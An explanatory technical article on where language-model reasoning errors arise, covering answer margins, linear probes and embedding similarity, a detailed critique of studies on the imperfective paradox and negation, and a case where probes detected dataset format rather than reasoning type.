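# Where language model reasoning errors arise: internal representations, answer selection, and why probes and behavioural tests disagree

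## How a model gets from a question to an answer, and where an error can enter

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It answers a question by continuing the text one piece at a time. When the answer is wrong, readers can seldom tell why from the text alone. The network may have failed to represent a distinction needed to answer the question, or it may have represented that distinction in the numbers it computes along the way and still answered incorrectly. Researchers can inspect those numbers in any model whose weights are public, and a growing body of work compares their findings with the model's answers.

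A model might be told that a carpenter was building a gazebo, then asked whether it follows that the carpenter built a gazebo, YES or NO. The right answer is NO, because the carpenter may have abandoned the work. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) found that most of the models tested treat such projects as finished.

### From tokens to a margin

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each layer works. An attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each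 block adds its result to the vector it received, so the vector at each position accumulates contributions as it passes through the layers. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a *hidden state*. LLaMA-2 13B, a mid-sized model, has 40 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 5,120 numbers.

In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The last position of the prompt is therefore the only one with access to the whole question. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this to explain why computations that depend on the full input tend to take place there. For the gazebo question, the hidden state at that position has to reflect the verbs in the first and second sentences and the instruction to answer YES or NO.

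The *readout* follows the last layer. The model rescales the final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a *logit*. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), four words with logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 get probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

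A yes/no question needs only two of these scores. Write *h* for the rescaled final hidden state, and *u* for the vector of the token YES minus the vector of the token NO. The *answer margin* is then

*m* = logit(YES) − logit(NO) = *u* · *h*

and if the model may output only those two tokens and takes the likelier one, the answer is YES when *m* is above zero and NO when it is below. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, build their analysis on this fact. Thousands of numbers shrink to one at this step. Whatever lies in *h* at right angles to *u* has no effect on the choice between YES and NO, however much it might tell an outside observer about the carpenter.

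Tests differ in whether they restrict the answer to two tokens. In a forced-choice test, researchers compare the logits of those two tokens and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. In a free-form test, the model can output anything, and researchers must decide how to score a reply that contains neither word.

Many current models also generate a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer. Every token they generate joins the context, so the position that produces YES or NO can attend to all of it. The readout works as before, but the hidden state it acts on now also depends on the generated text. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical results showing that a transformer cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through its layers, and that intermediate tokens enlarge what it can compute. Jiang and Zhai (2026),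 in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.4 shuffled lists of comparisons, such as who stands in front of whom, and asked a yes/no question about the two ends of the line. It answered 77.1% correctly with no reasoning tokens and 99.9% correctly at high effort, where it used about 2,050 reasoning tokens on average.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, errors can also enter during the reasoning, because a false sentence becomes input to everything the model writes after it. The hidden state at the end of the question can also differ from the one just before the answer, so it matters which one a researcher inspects.

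### What "decoding" means

The literature uses the word "decoding" for several of these steps. In Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, it means choosing a token after the model has computed the probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to its probability. Sampling can be adjusted with a setting called temperature, by which the logits are divided before the softmax. A lower temperature makes the draw more predictable without changing how the words rank. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the top word's probability from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

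Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, uses "decoding" to mean multiplying a hidden state by the readout matrix, which happens before any choice. Ma and Miyao use the word more loosely, contrasting it with "encoding" and applying it to everything that leads from an encoded sentence to a verdict. Ferrando and colleagues write of decoding information stored in representations, by which they mean that an outside observer trains a classifier to recover a label from hidden states, without using the model's own answer.

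These differences affect what a diagnosis implies. Suppose the gazebo question produces a margin of 4. Greedy choice gives YES every time, and plain sampling gives it about 98% of the time. If the rule for picking tokens caused the error, a different rule would fix it, but no temperature makes NO more likely than YES when the margin is positive. An error that Ma and Miyao place in "decoding" must therefore come from inside the network, in the layers or the readout. The terms *readout*, *token choice*, *decision* (for the whole route to the answer) and *probing* avoid this confusion.

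### Two accounts of an error

A *representational failure* is an error that occurs because the hidden states lack a distinction that the task requires. A *decision-time failure* is an error that occurs because the distinction is present in the hidden states but does not determine the answer.

A model's states might differ clearly between "was building" and "built" without marking that the first does not imply the second. Finding only this difference in wording shows that the model has information it could use to reach a correct verdict, but not that it reached one. A claim that the model failed at decision time therefore needs evidence that its states also marked the lack of implication. Jiang and Zhai draw a related distinction, borrowed from the psychology of reasoning, between interpreting a problem and drawing conclusions from it. They add that comparing answers cannot by itself show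 which stage failed.

Villuri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of decision-time failure that need different repairs. In the first, the margin is correctly higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but nearly all margins fall on the same side of zero. Adding a constant to the margins would correct the answers. In the second, a classifier trained on the hidden states recovers the verdict but the margin does not, because the direction *u* does not capture it, and adding a constant would not help. If the verdict can be recovered from neither the classifier nor the margin, they conclude that access to the model's internals would not help recover it, at least by linear methods.

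The contrast between the two accounts resembles Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction in linguistics between *competence*, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and *performance*, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argued that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction, and took its examples from developmental psychology. Infants drop toys as though gravity did not exist, but they do so because of poor motor control. They stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expect it to fall. The distinction can also confirm a deficit in competence. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language so that its vocal tract would not limit it, and it still failed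 to acquire syntax.

Because people dispute what it means for a machine to "know" something, Millière and Rathkopf distinguish performance from competence. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. A decision-time failure is one of several ways a competent system can perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf describe another case, in which an experimental model can run part of its network repeatedly before it answers. One item concerned someone who had to buy larger jars for glow sticks because the (blank) were too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few passes and "glow sticks" after more. In the short run, its internal states may well not have distinguished the right answer from the wrong one, which would make the error representational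 even though the model had the capacity to answer correctly. Competence is a separate question from the two accounts of error, which concern what happened on a particular run.

### What each kind of test measures

A behavioural test measures *behavioural accuracy*, the share of questions for which the model outputs the correct answer. This score also depends on whether the model followed the format and how it interpreted the question. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, showed how much the way of asking can matter. To test grammar, they compared the probabilities that a model assigns to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and separately asked the model which sentence was better English. Across six models of that period, comparing probabilities generally worked as well as asking the model, or better.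 Hu and Levy concluded that when a model fails a prompt, this is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the generalisation being tested.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a label, such as valid or invalid. They usually use logistic regression, which multiplies the hidden state by a set of weights, adds a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. Such a linear probe has a direction and a threshold, like the model's own yes/no readout. However, researchers fit the probe's direction and threshold to correct labels for the task at hand, while the model's readout was not fitted to those labels.

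That flexibility makes the testing procedure important. Marín's probes for LLaMA-2 13B had 5,120 weights and 600 examples. A linear classifier with more weights than examples can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even random ones, so only its score on examples held out of training is informative. Villuri and colleagues go further by holding out whole logical structures, training on 29 and testing on the thirtieth. Even a good score on new examples can reflect some other property that correlates with the label, so careful studies add control tasks that a probe should fail.

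A successful linear probe shows that a linear classifier can read the label from the hidden state at the layer and position tested, but not that later layers use it. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. A probe can also fail when the model has the information, which may be at another position or in a form that no linear classifier can detect.

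*Embedding similarity* needs no training. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers use it as a rough measure of how alike a model encodes two expressions, and rough is the word. Take a pair of two-number vectors, (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, which looks like near-identity, yet the sign of the second number tells them apart without error. Hidden states often share a large common component in just this way. The choice of layer matters as well. Marín compared the states of LLaMA-2 13B after a correct and an incorrect answer to the same query and found an average cosine of 0.99 at the input, 0.49 about a third of the way up, and 0.94 at the top. A comparison at the last layer alone would have suggested that the network hardly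 separates the two.

The *probe–behaviour gap* is probe accuracy minus behavioural accuracy on the same questions. A large gap often does not measure how much information the model holds but fails to use.

### Sensitivity and bias

Suppose a model judges equal numbers of valid and invalid conclusions. Its answer margins average 6 for the valid ones and 4 for the invalid ones, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The margin for an invalid conclusion would have to fall four standard deviations below average to reach zero, which happens about three times in 100,000, so the model in effect always answers YES and scores 50%.

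The margins still contain a lot of information. If the answer flipped at 5 instead of zero, the model would get about 84% of each group right, because 84% of a bell curve lies above the point one standard deviation below its average.

| Answer YES when the margin exceeds | Valid items answered YES | Invalid items answered YES | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
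| 5 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 6 | 50% | 2% | 74% |

*Sensitivity* is how well the margins separate the two groups, wherever the threshold lies. One measure is *d′*, the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, which is 2 here. Another is the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen valid item has a higher margin than a randomly chosen invalid one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect; here it is 0.92. *Bias* is the tendency to give one answer over the other, and it depends on where the margins as a whole lie relative to the threshold. The *threshold offset* measures this. Here the margins average 5 above the threshold, or about 3.5 standard deviations of all the margins taken together.

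Suppose a researcher trains a probe that recovers exactly this margin and nothing else. Fitted to correct labels, the probe will put its threshold near 5 and score 84%. The probe–behaviour gap is then 34 points, even though the probe has no information beyond the model's own output scores. A fair comparison would use the AUC of both the probe and the margin, or fit a threshold to the margin too. Villuri and colleagues reported a real model with much the same problem, which answered YES to every item.

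A milder bias can be detected from a model's answers alone. When Jiang and Zhai phrased their ordering puzzles with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 answered yes to 78% of questions, although the correct answer was no for half of them, and its accuracy was 70.9%. If every reply was a valid yes or no, it answered yes to about 99% of the questions where yes was correct and 57% of those where no was correct, so nearly all its errors were incorrect yes answers. Rewording some of the comparisons without changing the underlying order raised accuracy to 83.8%. This suggests that the bias depends on wording, though the answers can't be used to determine where in the network it arises.

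### When a prior outweighs the evidence

A *prior* is what a model favours before it takes the evidence in the prompt into account. Suppose a model's prior, a general expectation that people finish what they build, favours YES by 20 to 1, and the wording of the gazebo question, taken alone, favours NO by 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds for YES, 20 × 1/4, gives 5 to 1, so the evidence lowers the odds for YES without changing the answer.

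The same calculation works with margins, because the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities equals *e* raised to the power *m*. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a margin of about 3.0. Evidence of 4 to 1 in the other direction subtracts 1.4, leaving 1.6, or odds of 5 to 1. This description can fit a network's output even if the network doesn't store the two terms separately.

If the prior is the same for every question, it acts like the misplaced threshold in the worked example. It shifts all the margins by the same amount and keeps their ranking, so fitting one number corrects it. A prior that varies with content is harder to correct. If a model expects gazebos to get finished more often than cathedrals, the margins for the two questions shift by different amounts. An invalid item can then rank above a valid one, and no single threshold can correct that.

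An answer that follows the prior can be reasonable. Someone who hears in passing that a carpenter was building a gazebo last summer can reasonably expect that it was finished, if most such projects are. Following the prior becomes a mistake when the task requires setting it aside, as Ma and Miyao's main prompt did by casting the model as a strict logician and ruling out common-sense assumptions.

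## Unfinished actions judged complete: the imperfective paradox

If a boy was running in the park, it follows that he ran in the park, but if a carpenter was building a gazebo, it does not follow that the carpenter built one. Linguists call this difference between inferences from "was doing" to "did" the *imperfective paradox*, and the standard analysis comes from work by David Dowty in the late 1970s. Imperfective verb forms, such as the English past progressive ("was building"), present an action as under way, while the simple past ("built") presents it as a whole.

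The contrast depends on the kind of action. In 1957 the philosopher Zeno Vendler sorted verbs into four classes. States, such as knowing an answer, simply hold. Activities, such as running, take time and have no built-in endpoint. Accomplishments, such as building a house, also take time but do have one. Achievements, such as reaching a summit, happen in an instant. Linguists call a description *telic* if it includes an endpoint and *atelic* if it does not. Any part of a run is itself a run, so someone who was running has already run, but someone who has spent a week building a house has not yet built one. Telicity depends on the whole phrase, not just the verb. *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity* (Pruś, Steedman and Lopez, 2025) gives the example of swimming in a lake, which is atelic, and swimming across the lake, which is telic.

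The phrase "was building a house" seems to get its meaning from "build a house", which involves a finished house. Yet "She was building a house" can be true even if no house ever exists, which is a puzzle for theories of meaning. Dowty proposed that such a sentence is true if the house gets finished in every "inertia world", a possible course of events that continues without interruption. The actual world need not be an inertia world.

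### The test and its results

Ma and Miyao built ImperfectiveNLI, a set of 400 items on this contrast. (NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.) They chose 100 telic and 100 atelic verbs, drafted sentences with Google's Gemini model, and checked them by hand. Each verb appears in two items, one with an interruption and one without.

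Given an open accomplishment such as "The carpenter was building a gazebo", a model has to classify "The carpenter built a gazebo" as True, False or Unknown, and the right answer is Unknown. Interrupted accomplishments add a clause such as "but a storm destroyed the frame before the roof was on", which makes the right answer False. For activities, the right answer is True in both versions, because athletes who were running on the track when it started to hail did run on the track.

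Ma and Miyao gave these items to seven open-weight models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The main prompt asked for a single word, and the models always output their most likely token. The table shows the results for that prompt.

| Model | Open accomplishment: True (wrong) | Open activity: True (right) | Interrupted accomplishment: True (wrong) | Interrupted accomplishment: False (right) |
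|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 51% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 100% | 46% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 97% | 55% | 20% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 98% | 100% | 57% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 100% | 100% | 47% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 100% | 50% | 3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 97% | 100% | 75% | 14% |

Six of the seven models answered True to 94–100% of the open accomplishments. Ma and Miyao call this tendency *teleological bias*, from the Greek word for a goal. The near-perfect scores on activities are not evidence of competence, since a model that always answers True would also get them. The difference between the first two columns is the useful figure, at 0.44 for Qwen2.5 and at most 0.06 for the others.

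The results on the interrupted items look even worse, because the text states that the project failed. In every model except Qwen2.5, the interruption lowered the rate of True answers, in Llama-3.1 from 98% to 51%. The clause therefore had a large effect, though often not enough to change the answer, and Ma and Miyao's conclusion that the expectation of success overrides explicit cancellation is too strong. Qwen2.5, the best model on the open items, showed no such drop. Some of the low accuracy also comes from answering Unknown, which is a milder mistake. DeepSeek answered False to 4% of these items and True to 47%, which leaves about half for Unknown. That answer is not absurd for a model instructed to accept only what the text guarantees, since a carpenter whose frame blew down could have started again.

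### Prompts that move every answer together

Ma and Miyao then tried three other prompts. The first added the linguistic rule, with two example verbs of each kind. The second asked for a step-by-step analysis, including whether the action had a defined endpoint and whether it was completed. The third, the counterfactual prompt, asked the model to first list three ways the action could take place without its result. Llama-3.1 responded as follows.

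| Prompt | Open accomplishments: Unknown (right) | Open accomplishments: True (wrong) | Open activities: True (right) | Difference in True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict logic | 2% | 98% | 98% | 0.00 |
| Linguistic rule | 36% | 45% | 99% | 0.54 |
| Step by step | 67% | 33% | 65% | 0.32 |
| Counterfactual | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

Under the counterfactual prompt, the model no longer answered True to the statements that the carpenter had built the gazebo and that the athletes had run. Gemma-2 did the same. DeepSeek hardly changed, and still answered True to all the open accomplishments. Ma and Miyao describe the general pattern as a calibration crisis, in which models switch from judging every action complete to judging none complete.

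The counterfactual prompt is leading, however, because it presupposes that the action could occur without the result, which is false of running. A model that follows the instruction has to invent three such cases and then use them in its judgement. The step-by-step prompt is mildly leading too, because asking whether a run was "completed" suggests that it might not have been. The collapse on activities therefore reflects the instructions as much as the models' grasp of verbs.

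With the linguistic rule in the prompt, Llama-3.1 accepted 99% of the activities and 45% of the accomplishments. The prompt named only four of the 200 verbs, so the model must have had some information about which of the others have endpoints. The difference between the two acceptance rates reached 0.63 for Qwen2.5, but stayed at 0.06 for Mistral and zero for DeepSeek. These results are behavioural evidence that Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 could draw the distinction but did not fully apply it under the main prompt. The answers are not enough to tell whether the distinction was already active in the hidden states under the main prompt, or whether the models computed it only because the rule called for it.

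### What people answer

The error rates above are based on Unknown being the right answer, as it is in formal semantics, but ordinary speakers often disagree. In *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class*, Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2024) asked 108 native English speakers questions such as whether "I boiled an egg" must be true if "I was boiling an egg" is true. They answered on a slider between No and Yes. For activities, nearly everyone leaned towards Yes, as the theory predicts. For the 30 telic phrases, answers leaned clearly towards No in only four cases: writing a novel, finding a parking spot, reaching the summit and returning home. Answers leaned towards Yes for 12 of the 20 accomplishments, and participants were split on seven of the other eight.

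One participant reported judging how likely the person was to finish the action. People rarely stop halfway through eating a strawberry, but they often abandon novels. Others applied something closer to the formal rule and still answered Yes for walking up a mountain, perhaps because they would say they had walked up a mountain even if they had turned back halfway.

In the 2025 study, Pruś and colleagues added interruptions to the same phrases and collected about 50 responses to each. Almost all the achievements shifted towards No, but only about half of the accomplishments did. Some, such as writing a novel, could not shift because people already answered No. Responses to others stayed divided. In the sentence about reading a book, the reader lost interest and never finished the last chapter, but many participants still accepted "I read a book". Reading can count as an activity, so these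 participants did not require the reader to finish the book.

These findings show that some of ImperfectiveNLI's labels are disputable. Its telic list includes *mix*, *decorate* and *learn*, and the experts who labelled phrases for Pruś and colleagues at first disagreed over mixing the ingredients, decorating a house and learning to drive. Three native speakers checked Ma and Miyao's sentences for grammar, fluency and clarity but did not supply the labels, so the dataset has no human score to compare with the models' scores. Ma and Miyao acknowledge that theory and human judgement may diverge.

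The findings also suggest where the bias may come from, since a model trained on human text might learn to expect that people finish what they start. But people's answers vary greatly between phrases, while six of the seven models said True to nearly everything. If those six models have a prior about completion, it seems from their answers to depend much less on the phrase than people's does. The comparison is also imperfect because Ma and Miyao explicitly ruled out common-sense assumptions and Pruś and colleagues did not.

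### Larger and newer models

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the bias falls unevenly with size. The rate of True answers on open accomplishments was 100% at 1.5 billion parameters, 53% at 7 billion, 61% at 14 billion, 9% at 32 billion and 16% at 72 billion. The two largest models still accepted 92% and 97% of the activities, so they were not just answering Unknown more often. They did less well on interrupted accomplishments, correctly answering False 53% and 43% of the time. Ma and Miyao call the relation with size monotonic and describe the improvement at 32 billion as emergence. But there are only five models, all from one family, and two of them did worse than the next smaller one, so it's safer to say that the two largest are much less biased.

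Pruś and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 each question 100 times at each of three temperatures and got a far more varied set of answers. Without an interruption, GPT-4 never said that "I was building a house" implies "I built a house", and it never accepted the same inference for a snowman or a novel. It said Yes about 94% of the time for eating a strawberry and about as often for drinking a pint of beer. Its rate of Yes averaged 38% across the 20 accomplishments. With an interruption, the rate fell below 5% for every accomplishment except reading a book, where it rose from zero to 85%. GPT-4 therefore handled explicit interruptions far more consistently than the seven small models, and on many phrases it followed the formal rule more closely than people do. But without context, it accepted the valid inference from "was studying history" to "studied history" only a quarter of the time.

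Vallurupalli and Ferraro (2025), in *CoRE*, tested newer models on outcomes drawn from five-sentence stories, such as whether "Sam was sleeping well" means that "Sam slept well". They scored each answer category with F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed cases and false positives. Giving GPT-4o the story raised its score for True from 0.37 to 0.69 and for False from 0.50 to 0.64. Llama-3.1-70B gained less, from 0.41 to 0.44 for True and from 0.46 to 0.56 for False. The correct labels depend on what happened in the story, so a model that reasonably avoids choosing True or False without the story probably loses marks. The study is therefore better evidence about how models use context than about the paradox.

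### The claim that the distinction is encoded

Ma and Miyao's most ambitious claim is that the models encode the distinction between process and result, but an expectation of success overrides it when they answer.

Their evidence comes from embedding similarity. For each telic verb, they averaged the word-piece vectors within the progressive phrase ("was building") and within the simple past phrase ("built"), then computed the cosine between the two averages. They grouped the verbs into four classes: creation (*build*), consumption (*eat*), change of state (*repair*) and motion to a goal (*cross*). If models wrongly infer completion because they confuse the two forms, the classes with the most similar forms should produce the most errors. Motion verbs had a median similarity of about 0.78 and the lowest bias, while creation verbs had a median of about 0.75 and a higher bias. Across the four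 classes, the correlation between similarity and bias was −0.93, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

This is a sensible way to begin because the confusion account makes a prediction that could fail, and that prediction turned out to be wrong. Ma and Miyao present their conclusion in places as a hypothesis, and they list training and steering experiments as future work. But the evidence doesn't support a conclusion about where the seven models went wrong, for several reasons.

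The vectors came from bert-base-uncased, a 2018 encoder that reads text in both directions and was not one of the models in the behavioural test. A gap between what a network represents and what it answers can only be shown by measuring both in the same network. If BERT separates "was building" from "built", Llama-3.1 may do so too, but that has to be tested on Llama-3.1 itself.

The correlation also rests on only four points, so it would have to exceed 0.95 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level. Its *p*-value is 0.07. Two of the classes contain only nine verbs (consumption) and eight verbs (motion). Averaged over the seven models, the rate of True answers was 93% for change of state, 91% for consumption, 90% for creation and 84% for motion. The gap between creation and motion is about half a verb per model. Creation verbs don't stand out on the open items, although Ma and Miyao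 suggest that models are especially likely to answer True when an action brings an object into existence. Creation verbs do come last on the interrupted items, at 18% correct against 46% for motion verbs.

A more basic problem is that distinguishing "was building" from "built" is not enough for the task. "Was running" differs from "ran" in the same grammatical way, but "she was running" does entail "she ran". To answer correctly, a model has to register that building a gazebo has an endpoint and running does not, and that the progressive leaves open whether the endpoint was reached. All four verb classes in the similarity analysis are telic, meaning they have endpoints, so the analysis does not compare them with verbs that lack endpoints. A model could represent the two verb forms perfectly, not represent telicity at all, and still produce the pattern of answers that Ma and Miyao observed,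 in which case the failure would be representational.

Cosine similarity is a weak measure in any case. Contextual embeddings tend to lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have high cosines. A value of 0.75 therefore means little without the value for randomly paired phrases in the same layer. Every progressive phrase also contains the word "was", which the simple past phrases lack, so after averaging, part of any difference between the two vectors reflects that extra word. Two phrases can also be nearly identical by cosine and still differ reliably in the one respect that matters, as the earlier example with two-number vectors showed.

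Finally, no one measured the prior. Ma and Miyao attribute it to training text in which writers mention goals mostly when someone achieves them, but they did not count such cases or estimate how strongly each model expects a given project to succeed. They also offer another explanation, that models apply a shallow rule from "was doing" to "did" whatever the verb. An expectation about the world should be weaker for novels than for strawberries, as it is in people and to some extent in GPT-4, whereas a shallow rule should apply equally well to an invented verb.

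Work on telicity itself gives better evidence that encoders carry information about endpoints. *About Time* (Metheniti, Van de Cruys and Hathout, 2022) trained logistic regression on 6,173 annotated sentences to label verbs as telic or atelic from their vectors at each layer of BERT and related models. It found that the vectors captured telicity adequately even without further training, but that tense and word order biased the classification. *Do pretrained transformers infer telicity like humans?* (2021) compared people with BERT and RoBERTa on English sentences and on sentences with invented words. The models used some, but not all, of the cues that people use, and often relied more heavily on units of time.

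*Probing the Category of Verbal Aspect in Transformer Language Models* (2024) went further by changing the representations in BERT and RoBERTa. It found grammatical aspect mostly in the final layers, and adding the meaning of boundedness (having a limit) favoured perfective forms and disfavoured imperfective ones. So in these encoders, information about aspect could be read from the representations and also affected a prediction. This makes Ma and Miyao's conclusion more plausible than their own analysis does, but these networks are older and smaller, and choosing a verb form is a different task from judging an inference.

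### Negation as a companion case

With interrupted accomplishments, a model can give an answer that the text has just ruled out. Researchers have studied why this happens in more depth for the word "not". In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined six open-weight models, including versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2. They wrote 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each pair, they compared the logits of two candidate answers.

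The models preferred the right answer on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but on 45% to 58% of the negated ones. In 95% to 98% of the pairs, inserting the negation moved the margin in the right direction. Zhou and colleagues call this share "sensitivity". It is a looser measure than *d′* or AUC because any shift in that direction counts, however small. Suppose the margin for "frog" over "mammal" is 5 on the positive prompt and 2 on the negated one. The pair counts as sensitive even though the model still prefers the wrong answer on the negated prompt. The fall from 98% to 51% in Llama-3.1's answers to interrupted accomplishments suggests that the interrupting clause similarly shifts the margin, but not always far enough.

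Unlike Ma and Miyao, Zhou and colleagues intervened in the models that had made the errors. From a chosen layer upwards, they restricted attention so that each position could attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no useful information. This stopped late layers from drawing more information from the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, for instance from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. These figures are for the best layer in each model, so they somewhat overstate the gain, and about a third of the answers remained wrong. Still, if removing a late computation corrects an answer, the earlier layers must already have contained enough information to correct it.

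They also located the competing processes. In Llama-3.1, disabling attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while disabling it around layer 17 improved accuracy. Around layer 14, the output of the attention blocks tended to promote words that fit the negated description, so that "not gas" raised the score of "solid". By layer 4, a separate classifier could tell almost perfectly from the hidden state at the negated word whether "not" had preceded it. This only shows that the word "not" had been passed along, much as separating "was building" from "built" only shows that the verb form had. The interventions provide the evidence that the model went on to use the negation.

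An accuracy near 50% could reflect guessing, so Zhou and colleagues also tracked one model, OLMo-2, through its training. Its accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training and then partly recovered, which suggests it had learned a systematic preference for the positive answer.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that current open and closed models still repeat the same answer under negation in 37% to 71% of cases, for example giving "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. In their account, the network suppresses retrieval of the original answer and promotes a favoured alternative of the same type, such as "Paris", whereas Zhou and colleagues found suppression to be the weaker of two processes. Their remedy is a training objective that requires a larger shift in preference the more confident the original prediction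 was. This is consistent with a stronger prior needing a larger shift to overturn it. The objective reduced failures with less damage to general abilities than standard fine-tuning.

There is good causal evidence that many negation errors are failures at decision time, but we can't assume the same of errors in the carpenter example. The sentence about a storm destroying the frame contains no "not", and working out that no gazebo resulted requires knowledge about roofs and frames. The open accomplishments have no cancelling clause and require knowledge of verbs.

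### An experiment that would settle it

The seven models have public weights, so researchers could run the missing test. They would first record the answer margin (the logit of True minus the logit of Unknown) for every open item, then compute the AUC for how well it separates activities from accomplishments. If the margins are reliably higher for activities, the models rank the items correctly and the strict prompt leaves the threshold in the wrong place. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that the margin lacks the information, though it might still be present elsewhere in the hidden states.

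Researchers could test whether a model represents endpoints by training a probe on its hidden states, using the same model and prompt as the behavioural test. They would probe both the verb phrase and the last position, where the model has to answer. If the probe succeeds at the verb phrase but fails at the last position, that would suggest that the model represents endpoints but does not use them to answer the question. If it fails at both, that would favour the explanation that the model does not represent endpoints, although a linear probe can miss information encoded in another form.

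The prior needs to be measured separately. One could ask each model, with no instruction about logic, how often people who begin a given project finish it, and check whether those estimates predict how the margin varies across verbs. One could also test invented verbs. If a model accepts that someone who "was blicking a gazebo" has "blicked" it, a rule about verb forms explains the answer better than an expectation that people finish such projects.

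Researchers could then use patching or steering to test whether telicity information affects the answer. In patching, they would insert a hidden state recorded on an atelic phrase into the run on a telic one, check whether the margin moves towards True, and then do the reverse. In steering, they would move the hidden state along the direction for telicity. If this changes the answer in the expected way, the later layers use that information. If a probe easily decodes telicity but these interventions do not affect the answer, the hidden states contain the information but the later layers do not use it.

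The choice of sentences matters most for the probe. In ImperfectiveNLI, every verb belongs to only one of the two groups, so a probe could score well by learning a list of verbs. It could also do so by using the presence of an object, since the telic sentences usually have one and many of the atelic ones do not. Testing on new verbs removes only the first shortcut. Pairs that keep the verb constant are a better safeguard, and Metheniti and colleagues wrote some, such as "The boy is eating an apple" (telic) and "The boy is eating apples" (atelic). When both are put into the past progressive, only the second implies the simple past. Because the verb is the same in both, a probe that tells them apart cannot be relying on it.

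## Probes that succeed for the wrong reason: task format mistaken for reasoning

A probe for telicity could score well just by learning a list of verbs. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) documents a real case of this kind, in which a probe's perfect score was almost no evidence about reasoning.

Sahoo and colleagues examined the claim that language models have separate internal representations for three classical types of reasoning. Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are. Induction generalises from observed cases, and abduction looks for the best explanation of the evidence. For each type, they took 250 problems from a public benchmark. The deductive problems came from LogiQA 2.0, which gives a passage, a question and four options. The inductive ones were four-option science questions from ARC-Challenge. The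 abductive ones came from αNLI, which gives two observations and asks which of two hypotheses explains them better.

Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 40 layers, answered 86% of the 750 problems correctly with its thinking mode switched off. Sahoo and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last position of each prompt, before the model had generated any text, and trained a linear probe at every layer to classify the type of reasoning. Accuracy on held-out problems was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32. With shuffled labels, a score that high would occur less than once in 5,000 attempts. The hidden states for the three types of reasoning also formed clearly separate clusters. Researchers often take results like these as evidence that a model handles each type of reasoning differently.

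### One label under two names

Every deductive problem came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI. The labels for reasoning type and dataset therefore matched exactly, so a probe trained to identify the dataset also scored 100%. The datasets differ in subject, vocabulary, layout and number of options, and any of these differences could have allowed the probe to separate the reasoning types. When Sahoo and colleagues kept only the two four-option datasets, the probe was still nearly perfect, so the number of options was not the only cue.

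They also tried a classifier that received only the number of options. They cite its 33.3% accuracy as evidence that this feature helps, but guessing would do equally well. Such a classifier should reach about 67%, since it can identify every two-option problem and guess between the other two types. Something probably went wrong in that step, though the main argument doesn't depend on it.

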